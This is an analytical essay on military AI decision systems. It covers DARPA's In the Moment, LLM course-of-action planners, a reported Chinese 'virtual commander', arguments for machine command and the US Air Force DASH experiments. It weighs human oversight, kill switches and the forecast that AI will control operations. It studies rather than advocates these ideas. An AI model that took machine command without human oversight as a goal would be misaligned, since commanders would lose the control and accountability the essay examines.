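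For the next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios, added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries and showed participants the options that the decision maker had rejected. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives but not for quality of life. It predicted them for both after the researchers recalculated people's attributes by comparing each answer with those of a larger reference group. They devised this method after seeing the disappointing result for quality of life, so the second finding needs to be confirmed in a new study. Because they had changed several things at once, it is also unclear how much the severity scores helped. If the scores helped a lot, some of the earlier disagreement was about facts.

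Phase 2 of the programme began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to move from small units to mass-casualty events, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* also adds cyber security, where a defender may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a system running. The algorithms must now balance several attributes at once and predict which of them a situation requires. The page describes the aim as "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the machine decides without a person supervising each decision.

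The goal for delegation also rose, from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes this as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which would give AI a surprising amount of authority. Kitware elsewhere describes it, more plausibly, as how often people should prefer an aligned algorithm to a baseline one.

McVay and colleagues, who include the leader of CACI's evaluation team, report exactly 85% in a test that combined several attributes. These were how much a medic weighs a patient's moral responsibility for the situation, favours the medic's own unit, protects the medic's own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. The researchers recruited 75 military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and based the results on 64 of them.

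Alignment also predicted trust in this study, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. This is compatible with the 85% figure, because people forced to choose between two options may choose consistently even when they trust neither very much. The result shows that medics prefer a machine with their own priorities to one without them. It does not show whether they would rather keep the decision themselves, or whether the machine they prefer treats patients better, since a medic with poor priorities would presumably like a machine that shared them.

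The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a similar trial in October 2025 at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* says that participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them, and learned only afterwards that the medic was AI. The announcement gave no results, but it said that delegation could let an experienced medic's principles guide other practitioners. However, if people trust machines that decide as they do, novices may prefer a machine that decides like a novice to one modelled on an experienced medic.

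### The Chinese virtual commander

In the 2024 press article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen described a much fuller imitation. A laboratory at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University had reportedly built a "virtual commander" that mirrored human commanders' experience, personality and flaws. It supposedly had "supreme command authority" in large computer war games.

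*Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025) proposes a software commander for simulations of joint campaigns, in which several services fight together. These simulations are hard to run without people because the simulated headquarters cannot make intelligent decisions. Jia and colleagues base their models of the commander's thinking and behaviour on what the English abstract calls "natural decision-making" theory, probably the field of research that includes Klein's work. The abstract calls the design a feasible solution but reports no test of it.

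The abstract also does not mention copying any particular general. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* says the software can mimic different senior commanders, such as the aggressive Peng Dehuai. It also says the default commander is calm and unemotional, and that the program deletes some of its knowledge when its limited memory is full. These details may be accurate, but there is reason for caution. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* accused the same newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, of completely misrepresenting an earlier paper from the same journal. Baidu's shares had fallen 11.5% in a day after the newspaper's story.

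Even in Chen's account, the software commands only simulated forces, and China forbids AI from leading real ones. This point appears increasingly often in official writing. In 2025, a Chinese military newspaper published 153 articles asserting the human commander's final authority over AI-enabled operations, up from 45 in 2018, according to a count by War on the Rocks.

Simulated commanders with personalities were not new either. *Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) described an American war simulation in which one model assessed the situation and chose a course of action, while another biased the choice according to the commander's leadership style. More recently, the US Army's staff college used language models in an exercise to play a headquarters above the students' own (*AI as a Higher Headquarters*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

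Copying a decision maker's flaws can be an advantage in a simulation, though it would be a defect in a decision aid. A staff that wants to know how a plan would fare under a rash commander needs a simulated commander who is rash.

### Language models as planners

A large language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text from what comes before. To get a course of action from it, a staff officer enters the mission, the terrain and the forces on both sides, often with passages of doctrine and a required format. The model continues the text with a plan that gives units, tasks, places and times. It has learned from the text of a vast number of writers, most of whom never held a command, and it isn't trained to reproduce any one commander's decisions.

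That breadth helps with the frozen river, because a model trained on text about winter can connect thick ice with infantry crossing on foot, provided someone includes the frost in its input. But the model can also write a fluent order that sends a battalion down a road that doesn't exist.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes how US Army researchers imagine staff officers planning with an AI system. The officers would state an objective, set limits such as a minimum distance from mountains, and correct a draft plan with remarks like "approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen". They could also change how much weight the system gives to different goals, for example seizing an enemy position or protecting soldiers. The system would revise its plans as reports came in, and people would make the final selection. Gallitelli (2025),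 an Italian infantry officer, also wants AI to enhance human decisions rather than replace them.

COA-GPT, an Army research program, is an early version of this approach. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as combining military doctrine, language models and rounds of human feedback. Its developers tested it in scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, where they could measure the result of a plan without asking whether a particular officer would have approved it.

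The same study uses history as the standard. The researchers removed names, dates and places from ten battles and checked that language models could not identify them. Military officers and models then analysed the same scenarios, and the researchers compared both sets of analyses with what had actually happened. This means a model can do better than the officers, which would be impossible if their answers were the standard. But a model that recommends a sound plan may lose marks because the real commander won with a reckless one.

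A planner also needs priorities. Defending from the ridge at the river may save soldiers but abandon a village on the bank, and even an accurate forecast doesn't show how to weigh the soldiers against the village. If the commander doesn't set these weights, they will in effect come from the model's training.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that someone deciding whether to delegate to a machine should consider how closely its values match their own, how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. In the Moment's score covers only the first of these. A planner with slightly different values may be worth using if it judges the enemy far better than the commander does. Even perfectly matched values are little use if the machine misjudges hazards such as ice. Trusting a machine with whatever problem arises would require nearly perfect values and complete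 trust in its knowledge, conditions that are rarely met.

### When two trusted officers disagree

Suppose two equally trusted medical officers serve in the same brigade. One strongly favours the brigade's own soldiers and has an attribute value of 90. The other hardly favours them and has a value of 10. An injured soldier from the brigade and an injured enemy prisoner arrive together, and one must be treated before the other. Treating the soldier first has a value of 100, and treating the prisoner first has a value of 0.

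Averaging the officers gives a target of 50, which is equally far from both choices, so Kitware's arithmetic produces a tie. *Steerable Pluralism* leaves such ties out when it calculates accuracy. Turek's comparison with radiologists doesn't break the tie either, since both choices lie within the range of trusted opinion.

In the Moment usually tries to match the model to the person who would delegate the decision. SeaWaves' *DARPA taps RTX to attune AI decisions to human values* quotes the more flexible aim of matching "a user or a group of users", and *From Talk to Triage* argues that the right values depend on the field, the task and the user. This works if the officers run separate hospitals with different tasks. If they work alternate shifts in the same tent, the prisoner's place in the queue depends on whose settings are loaded when he arrives. Priorities already vary between human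 medics, but an army that installs the settings has chosen to allow that variation.

What the developers should train the model to match depends on what the officers disagree about. If they differ over whether the prisoner will survive the wait, the developers should use whichever prediction has proved more accurate rather than match either officer. If they differ over priorities, the rules of engagement come first. In Kitware's example, those rules require neutral treatment, so neither officer's preference for or against the brigade's soldiers should affect the choice. Where the rules leave room for judgment, as they may on whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones, the officer who is accountable for the result has the best claim to decide what the model should match.

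The chain of command, not the contractor, should also settle the dispute before the system is in use. *When Disagreement Matters* argues that in national-security AI, the outcome depends on which forum receives a disagreement, as well as on contracts, evidence and the market. The In the Moment researchers have already made part of the decision by choosing the attributes. If two medics differ over something the probes don't measure, such as how much weight to give a patient's own wishes, the system can't represent their disagreement.

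Even if people agree on whom a system should match, and that person deserved to be chosen, the system still copies that person's mistakes. Kitware's aligned system broke the rule of neutrality because its target called for it, and this counted as success in the alignment score. McVay and colleagues define a nearly identical attribute but call it "affiliation focus", which sounds less like a fault than "ingroup bias". A system that copies a medic who breaks the neutrality rule could break it in every unit that installs it, not just for the patients in one tent.

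Developers could try to copy the decisions a person would make under better conditions. *Position* (2026), a paper on making AI mirror human reasoning, includes a survey about an AI that allocates kidneys as respondents would want to if they had enough time and information. This approach would avoid some mistakes caused by haste. But nobody can observe those decisions, so developers would have to ask medics about them when the medics have time to think, and the medics might state principles they don't follow at work, as the experts did with the knowledge engineers.

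A simpler safeguard is to remove every option that breaks a rule before the system calculates which one to choose. In Kitware's example, a neutrality rule would stop the system from using group membership to decide. The safeguard would not catch a medic's habit of underestimating internal bleeding unless somebody noticed the habit and wrote a rule against it.

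## What it would mean for a machine to be an equal partner

Human-machine teaming is a general name for dividing a task between people and software. Military writers often use it both for an officer who reads a program's advice before deciding and for a medic who leaves triage decisions to an algorithm. Because the term applies regardless of who makes the final decision, it doesn't distinguish a partner from an assistant.

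### Four roles

In the hypothetical example, the brigade commander must decide where to put the reserve battalion before the enemy division crosses the river. A machine could have any of four roles in that decision.

As a decision aid, the machine can recommend moving the reserve to the southern ford, or warn that the current plan leaves the ford open, but the reserve does not move until the commander orders it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) lists four properties that keep a model in this role. Officers can reject its output without disrupting their work. They can see which model, data and rules produced it. Unclear or high-stakes cases go automatically to a higher level for review. The output cannot directly trigger the use of force. By that last standard, a program whose recommendation becomes an order unless somebody cancels it within a minute is more than an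 aid.

A machine that is an equal partner has as much say in a decision as the commander. If the commander wants the reserve in the north and the machine's analysis favours the south, neither view alone is enough to send the order.

As a delegate, the machine decides by itself within limits that a person has set. A commander might let software direct artillery at bridging vehicles on the far bank of a river until midnight, using no more than 200 shells. The software would then choose the targets and when to fire without asking.

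*Mission Command on Semi-Automatic* (Hennig, Schwartz and Bailey, 2017), an article on US Army research, distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Under "command by directive", a person controls every step, as with a bomb-disposal robot on a joystick, so nothing is really delegated. Under "command by plan", a person picks points on a map and the software finds a route between them. Under "command by intent", the machine receives only an objective, such as securing an area, and works out the rest. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) recommends something similar, in which commanders keep ultimate authority over the mission and let AI carry out parts of it. In its example of a wounded soldier and an uncrewed ground vehicle, the commander states an intent instead of steering the vehicle.

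A machine commander makes military decisions and has them carried out without waiting for a human. It would choose whether to hold the river bank or fall back to the ridge, and it would order the battalions into position. The boundary with delegation is blurred, because a human brigade commander also works within limits that the division sets. A practical way to distinguish them is to ask whether the machine chooses the course of action or carries out part of a plan that a person chose. Command by intent therefore comes close to machine command once the machine controls several units rather than one robot.

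| Role | Who may propose | Who may object | Who can block | Who prevails in a disagreement | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision aid | Both | Both, but the machine can only warn | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Equal partner | Both | Both | Both | Neither automatically | Unsettled, since only the commander can be punished |
| Delegate | Machine, which can act without approval | The person who set the limits | That person, if there is time | Machine within the limits, unless the person steps in | The people who set the limits and switched it on |
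| Machine commander | Machine | Subordinates and any human supervisor | A supervisor with an off switch, if there is time | Machine | Unsettled |

### Who has called for a partnership

The idea of the computer as a colleague is older than military expert systems. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) imagined directing a battle with the computers of his day. An officer would formulate the problem one day and spend the next with a programmer. A week later, the computer would assemble the program in 5 minutes, run it in 47 seconds and print a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that only suggested a tactic to explore, by which time the battle would be over. Licklider wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

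Licklider had kept track of his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, mostly by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. The computer would take over that work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and the machine would have a "clearly secondary status" in tasks such as diagnosis. The machine he described was a decision aid. But he conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would do little thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980.

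The philosopher Manuel De Landa saw partnership as an alternative to what armed forces wanted. Street Tech's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, a review of his 1991 book of the same name, quotes his fear that expert systems would go from advising human experts to replacing them, and would eventually gain "executive capabilities". He hoped that better interfaces could bring about a "people-computer partnership" instead. A 1992 review, reprinted in Burning Shore's *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2024), adds that his methods for keeping people involved included intelligent networks and massively parallel programming. De Landa mainly wanted computers to help people work with one another in new ways, which is a different aim from giving a machine a say in command.

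In the 2010s the Pentagon began to talk about people and machines as teams. Hennig and colleagues quote Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, predicting "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". GovCIO Media's *Under Pentagon's Plans, There's An 'AI' in Team* describes two of the projects. The Air Force's research laboratory was developing a decision aid, a "synthetic partner" that would monitor an airman's physical, mental and emotional state and take it into account before recommending a course of action. The Army's laboratory wanted robots that could be delegated tasks and behave more like teammates, which meant reliably carrying out a specific set of behaviours with as little guidance as possible.

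DARPA's language went further. When DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a research campaign costing more than two billion dollars, its director, Steven Walker, spoke of turning computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes future machines that would "function more as colleagues than as tools". In Defense One's *Inside DARPA's Ambitious 'AI Next' Program* (2019), Valerie Browning, a DARPA official, said she expected a trusted partner to know something about the world, behave appropriately in new situations, and recognise when it lacked the experience to do so. A partner of this kind might have noticed that the river had frozen. But Browning was describing competence, and the 2018 announcement did not mention authority over decisions.

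*Better Together* (Harrison, 2019), a monograph by a US Army major, proposed a closer collaboration in which people and "synthetic cognitive partners" would go back and forth over a problem. The machine would analyse the data, and the person would judge whatever was subjective or tacit. This relies on the two being good at different things. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* likewise notes that people generally view human and machine thinking as complementary. But complementary abilities don't imply equal authority, since a general who needs a meteorologist's skills still outranks the meteorologist.

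More recently, retired general David Petraeus predicted that armed forces would have "agentic AI staff officers" within four years, according to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026). Staff officers advise and write orders, so the AI versions would mostly be decision aids too. But Petraeus also expects central command systems that direct weapons with little or no human involvement.

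Most of these proposals are for machines that give useful help. Licklider, the Pentagon's laboratories and DARPA did not ask for equality, which comes from reading words such as "partner" and "colleague" literally. Writers who do want machines to have real authority have tended to propose putting them in command rather than making them equals.

### A machine in command

William McClure, an Air Force lieutenant colonel and aerospace engineer, argued that machine command should be taken seriously. His Air War College paper, *Technology and Command* (2000), described a machine that acts "not as an assistant, but as the decision maker and executor". A forum in 1987 had already called for an open debate on a "software commander" before technology settled the matter.

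Modern armies prefer to give subordinates an objective and let them decide how to reach it. McClure thought this worked well only when resources were plentiful, because units acting independently waste them. In experiments with flatter hierarchies, troops were more likely to use up precision-guided weapons too quickly. He concluded that a smaller US military would have to direct its forces centrally again, but over a much larger area and with more information than one person could absorb.

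The rest of the argument is about speed. McClure defined a commander's "characteristic time" as the time taken to complete one cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. The battlefield also has a characteristic time, set by how quickly events unfold. While the commander's cycle is shorter than the battlefield's, results are roughly proportional to effort, so doubling the resources might halve the time needed to reach an objective. Once the battlefield's cycle is shorter, the battle appears chaotic. Slightly less than double the resources may then achieve nothing, while slightly more may cut the time to a tenth. A machine that reacted quickly enough would deal with each change while its effects were still predictable. For large operations, McClure put the battlefield's characteristic time at about a day and expected it to fall below an hour.

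Deciding faster helps only if deciding takes up much of the cycle. Suppose the brigade at the river needs one hour to collect reports, two to decide and three to move the reserve, while the enemy can switch crossing sites every two hours. A machine that decided instantly would cut the brigade's cycle from six hours to four, and the reserve would still arrive too late. The argument from speed is therefore stronger for weapons that act within seconds than for forces that must travel. McClure expected the battlefield's characteristic time to be longer at higher levels of command, which makes his case for a machine in charge of a whole theatre of war the hardest to defend.

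McClure expected to assemble the machine from parts that existed or soon would. Supercomputers would be its brain, military simulations and planning software its mind, and communications networks its nervous system. One such computer weighed 105,000 pounds, cost $94 million and performed up to 3.88 trillion operations a second, a speed that games consoles have since passed, though at lower precision. The software was a harder problem because, as McClure acknowledged, many combat models treated war as more orderly than it is. Senior officers would evaluate the machine in regular war games and developers would retrain it, so this design, too, depends on the officer-selection assumption.

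For safety, an internal "governor" would keep the machine from consuming too many resources or creating vulnerabilities, and a human supervisor would have a kill switch. McClure wanted a machine because people are too slow, yet the switch would help only if a person recognised a mistake in time. He admitted he was presuming there would be time.

McClure thought the greatest resistance would come from what he called the human element of command. One of the four obstacles he discussed was responsibility. An army can give a machine authority but can't hold it accountable for lives. The public and its leaders might also refuse to accept casualties from a machine's decisions, even if those decisions were correct or better than a human's. He called this problem intractable.

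Legal authority was another obstacle. US law makes the commanders of major commands responsible to the president and the secretary of defense, and authority passes down from them. The official definition of command referred to authority over subordinates "by virtue of rank or assignment". According to McClure, no one had seriously considered what would happen if something other than a person exercised such authority. Legislators could change the law, though, so this obstacle is less fundamental than the problem of responsibility.

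He also doubted that machines could be creative. People handle unfamiliar events by drawing analogies or asking specialists, but nobody can explain exactly how they do it, so McClure thought it unclear how to model the process. This obstacle has weakened the most, because developers can train models without such an explanation. Harrison cited the game-playing program AlphaZero as evidence that AI was capable of intuition and creativity. Even so, War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, describes belief in human intuition as a foundation of the US policy of keeping people in the loop.

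The last obstacle was empathy. Commanders have to tell from soldiers' voices and eyes whether they are confident or pretending, afraid or tired. McClure suggested that people who had grown up with microwave ovens, video recorders and the internet might come to trust a machine as earlier soldiers had trusted their officers. That is a weak reply, because using a microwave takes far less trust than obeying an order that may get you killed. His better point was that human commanders tire, become emotional under stress and leave for their next post just as they have learned the job.

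McClure saw three choices for the US military. It could resist machine command and accept a limit on how fast it could fight. It could let a computer plan and run a whole theatre while claiming that "the human will always be in command", which he thought would create numerous problems. Or it could recognise that for some missions only a machine could stay ahead of the enemy. As evidence that automated command was coming, he wrote that a senior US officer considered it inevitable, but his endnote attributes that view to a Chinese major general.

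Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, makes the bolder forecast that AI will entirely control military operations after 2030, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any force with humans in the loop will lose. His main evidence is the US targeting system Maven. By his account, it made targeting five times faster, and adding Anthropic's Claude model brought a further tenfold increase. The system made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Maven's record is impressive evidence about finding and striking targets, but deciding what a campaign should achieve is a different task. The forecast also depends on AI that equals people at every cognitive task, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest. He still wants officers to understand war as deeply as possible.

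Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the spread of AI. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that it makes the human role in command more important. In a 2025 thesis at McClure's institution, Michael Brode insists on keeping a person in the loop, according to Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*.

### What happens when the partners disagree

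Suppose the commander at the river wants to keep the reserve battalion at the northern bridge, and the machine recommends the ford thirty kilometres to the south. A position halfway between them would leave the battalion fifteen kilometres from both crossings, so either the commander or the machine has to be overruled.

If the commander always prevails when the two disagree, the machine is a decision aid, however carefully the commander listens to it. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) describes US Army briefings in which subordinate commanders restate the mission and explain their plans, risks and needs. They can raise doubts, and the superior can correct misunderstandings or adjust the plan. A machine could take part in a similar exchange and might give excellent warnings. But these briefings are designed for people of unequal rank, and the superior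 remains in command afterwards.

If the machine always prevails, the officer is not a partner either and only signs the order. This can happen without anyone planning it. Harrison mentions a criticism that automated recommendations can come to resemble directives while seeming to relieve the decision maker of responsibility. Determining a machine's actual role would require looking at what happened in past disagreements as well as at the official rules.

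An army could instead adopt a rule for settling disagreements, but then whoever wrote the rule has made the decision. If the rule is to choose the plan with lower expected losses, its writer has decided that losses matter more than the road junction. If the rule is to follow whichever side is more certain, the outcome depends heavily on how an engineer chose to scale the program's certainty. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) proposes building the commander's intent into the algorithm beforehand, so that the process doesn't have to pause for human input. Human choices could then still guide a fast process, but they would be the choices of whoever wrote the intent, perhaps a week earlier and under different conditions.

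The brigade could also refer each dispute to the division commander. The brigade commander and the machine would then be equals, but only as advisers, because the division commander would make the decision.

A mutual veto, under which the reserve would move only if both agreed, looks more promising. Armed forces use a rule of this kind for nuclear weapons, where two people must act together to launch. It works there because doing nothing is the safe result when they disagree. At the river, doing nothing also has consequences. The reserve is already in the north, so a deadlock keeps it there, as the commander wants. If it had started in the south, a deadlock would have kept it there, as the machine recommended. The veto gives the two equal power to stop a move, but when they disagree, the earlier decision about where to put the battalion determines the outcome.

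Tossing a coin would treat both views equally, but no sensible army would do that when one side might have better evidence. If the army compared the evidence instead, someone would have to judge which side's was better.

A defender of partnership could reply that this test asks for too much, because two people can think a problem through as equals even when one of them has the final say. Suppose the commander and the machine disagree on 20 decisions out of 100, and the commander adopts the machine's view in 10. Their influence looks equal, but the commander chose which 10 to concede, might have given way only on minor matters, and could stop listening tomorrow. Equal influence of this kind may well be useful, and it is a good way of using a decision aid, but it gives the machine no authority.

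Responsibility also gives an officer good reason to demand the last word. If a decision needs two equal votes and only the human can be punished for the result, the officer may have to answer for a disaster that the machine's vote made impossible to prevent.

### Equality task by task

The most plausible version of equal partnership divides the decisions. In an operating theatre, the surgeon decides where to cut and the anaesthetist decides how to keep the patient safely asleep. Each normally prevails in their own field, and neither is the other's assistant. Similarly, a machine might make the final decision on routes and fuel, while the commander decides whether to abandon the village on the river bank. Kahneman and Klein's finding that expertise is fractionated, with professionals skilled at some of their tasks but not others, supports such a division because neither partner has to be the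 better judge of everything.

Military tasks overlap, which makes authority over them hard to divide. If the machine decides that the unit only has enough fuel for a route through a village, it has largely decided what happens to the village. If the commander can reject the route, the machine no longer has final authority over routes. Surgeons and anaesthetists also have conflicts, but they can argue as professionals who are both answerable for the patient, and the hospital, not the surgeon, appoints the anaesthetist.

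The power to change the division of tasks therefore matters as much as the division itself. If the commander can take a task back at any time, the machine is a delegate for that task. To make the two equal within the brigade, a higher headquarters would have to assign the machine tasks that the brigade commander could not take back. That is possible, but the higher headquarters would then be deciding in advance who prevails, and it would share responsibility for the results.

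Such boundaries also change in practice. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank as saying that the command is constantly refining its human oversight of AI. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency as spread between people and machines along a spectrum, across many places and connected systems. A single headquarters could use software to help with planning, delegate supply to it, and not use it when dealing with villagers. Calling the whole arrangement a partnership would hide these differences.

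### Phalanx and Patriot

Armed forces have long let machines decide when to fire, and McClure described two examples as they stood in 2000. The US Navy introduced Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles at close range, in 1979. In automatic mode it searches for and detects targets, assesses the threat, tracks the targets, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them. Ships generally used this mode at general quarters, when the crew is at its battle stations. The Army's Patriot air-defence missile system also has an automatic mode. Its designers included this mode to cope with the attacks they foresaw in Western Europe in the 1980s, and Army doctrine called for its use in defence against ballistic missiles.

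In these modes, both systems are delegates. People choose the task, set the limits and switch the mode on, and the machine decides within those limits whether and when to shoot. Phalanx isn't a partner, because it doesn't offer the captain a second opinion.

The operator can override the Phalanx gun, but this may be of little use. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds. McClure thought that Phalanx reacts so quickly that intervening would be irrelevant and might even make the outcome worse. An operator who suspected that the target was a friendly aircraft might not have enough time to stop the gun.

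McClure saw these weapons as early examples of what a machine commander could do, but Phalanx doesn't choose where the ship sails or whether it should fight. The two systems are good evidence that armed forces will delegate a narrow decision when a human would be too slow to save the ship. That is a poor precedent for letting a machine place a brigade's reserve, because the commander has hours to think and many more things to consider.

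The same equipment can also change roles. When an operator has to approve each Patriot launch, the software that recommends targets is a decision aid. Switching to automatic mode makes it a delegate without any change to its code. This complicates promises about human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said people will "always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to TechSpot. For a weapon like Phalanx in automatic mode, that can be true only if switching it on counts as the final decision about every target it then fires at. The officer who gives that order is responsible for every one of those shots, including any at targets that nobody on board had time to identify.

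## The case for partnership and the trials that test it

The case for letting officers and machines decide together rests on three claims: battle now moves faster than staffs can plan, machines write plans at least as good as those of human staffs, and an officer working with a machine does better than either alone. The US Air Force has made versions of all three, and its 2025 series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), supplies much of the public evidence. But the Air Force doesn't conclude that the machine should be an equal. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the experiments, said that a person would always make the final decision.

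### Whether battle outruns planning

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025) told software companies that the service's command systems suit low-intensity conflict and leave the burden of deciding to people. It argued that crews need automation that works through many complex decisions faster and better to beat an enemy of similar strength. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, the side that gathers information, decides and issues orders faster can "effectively lap the slower decision-makers".

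The people who manage air battles report being swamped with taskings, which are orders to deal with a particular target or problem. "We get so many taskings at once," Senior Airman Besner Carranza said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Captain Adam Sochia, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, said in 2026 that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for each tasking before it had the new software. But both were describing exercises whose organisers set out to keep the crews saturated with work, so their remarks are weak evidence of how often a real battle would give a staff more work than it could handle.

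Faster planning helps less when carrying out the plan takes hours, as with the brigade's slow-moving reserve. In DASH-3, the third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and software took less than one. If a bomber then needs two hours to reach its target, the software shortens the whole operation by 13%, from 139 minutes to 121. But if the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in fifteen minutes, and a weapon is already within range, only the software would produce a plan in time to hit it.

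Faster planning can help ground forces too. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes software that searches for better starting positions for armoured units and simulates the results. The paper concludes that the program can finish a full analysis during a battle quickly enough for some decisions. For others, it may have to show the commander each evaluation as it finishes. How the commander and the system should interact remained an open question, which is a problem for proposals to make them partners.

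Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) raise a more basic objection in *AI Command and Staff*, an article in Military Strategy Magazine. They ask how commanders can command once battle moves faster than they can understand it and adapt. In their view, enthusiasts for automated planning treat speed as the goal and risk violence that no longer serves a political aim.

The need for speed doesn't support equal partnership, even though the enemy sets the pace, whatever commanders would prefer. An equal partner has to form a view and have it heard, so a pair that includes a human can't decide faster than the human can think. Extreme time pressure is a reason to delegate the decision to the machine, as ships do with Phalanx. When there is enough time for both partners to deliberate, the argument from speed is much weaker.

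### How the Air Force set up DASH

The organisers of the 2025 experiments started from the Transformational Model, an Air Force scheme that divides command and control into 52 decisions. The part on battle management has 13 functions, and each experiment tested software for one of them.

| | DASH-1 | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Military operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
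| Software teams | Four companies and one Air Force team | Six companies and one Air Force team | Six companies and one Air Force team |
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Build complete courses of action |

Each event lasted about two weeks. The programmers watched a crew of air battle managers fight a simulated battle with their usual tools, wrote software to help the crew, and revised it on the crew's advice. All three events took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies without access to secret networks could take part.

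The Air Force Research Laboratory asked the same questions in its invitation to DASH-1 and in its invitation to DASH-3, *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025). It asked how many occasions for a decision the team of people and software recognised or missed, how fast the team decided, how free of error its decisions were, and how confident the operator was in the result. It also asked about technical requirements for future software. The organisers would assess each program on decision speed, correctness, completeness and the user's experience.

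The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators' performance and workload in DASH-2 and was a partner in the other experiments. The Air Force therefore ran the tests, graded them and announced the results. Most of the published figures come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for an Air Force wing, or from interviews with the officers in charge.

Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that DASH-1 crews with software took, on average, a seventh of the time to decide that people alone took. The software responded to more than twice as many problems and generated three times as many valid solutions, which could be anything from striking a target to refuelling a friendly aircraft. Christopher Cannon, the colonel in charge, said the software made mistakes about as often as people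 did, and called that "not bad for a week's worth of coding".

Every crew faced a battle without the software first, then a similar one with it. By the second battle, the crews had practised and had spent days explaining the task to programmers, which is a good way to get better at it. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain, but the gain is too large for practice alone. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

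### Two accounts of DASH-2

In DASH-2, crews had to match weapons to targets, choosing from Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools as well as aircraft. Simulated battles lasted 45 minutes. When a tasking arrived, the software copied it and gave the battle manager a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking.

Two accounts of the results appeared within days of each other in September 2025. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* was the official release. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the series, gave the other account when he described the experiment to reporters at a conference.

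| | Official release | General Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Recommendations in under ten seconds | About 8 seconds, against about 16 minutes for the staff |
| Quantity | 30 times as many options as people alone | 10 courses of action, against 3 from the staff |
| Quality | Accuracy "on par with human performance" | Some courses of action were not completely viable |

The general called the errors subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that the software might pair a target with a heat-seeking weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. He blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better. For the foreseeable future, he said, a person would have to check that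 the plans were viable.

The accounts are compatible, because human staffs also make mistakes, and software that is just as accurate can still give the commander far more plans that won't work. One company's software produced valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and a single correction would have raised that above 90%. Suppose the staff was also right 70% of the time. About one of its three courses of action would be bad, compared with three of the software's ten. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At the same error rate, about 90 of those 300 would be bad.

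An expert system's mistakes are also likely to resemble one another. If three officers each choose a weapon, one of them may well consider cloud cover. A program that ignores cloud will ignore it in every plan it proposes, so the commander can't catch the mistake by comparing the plans.

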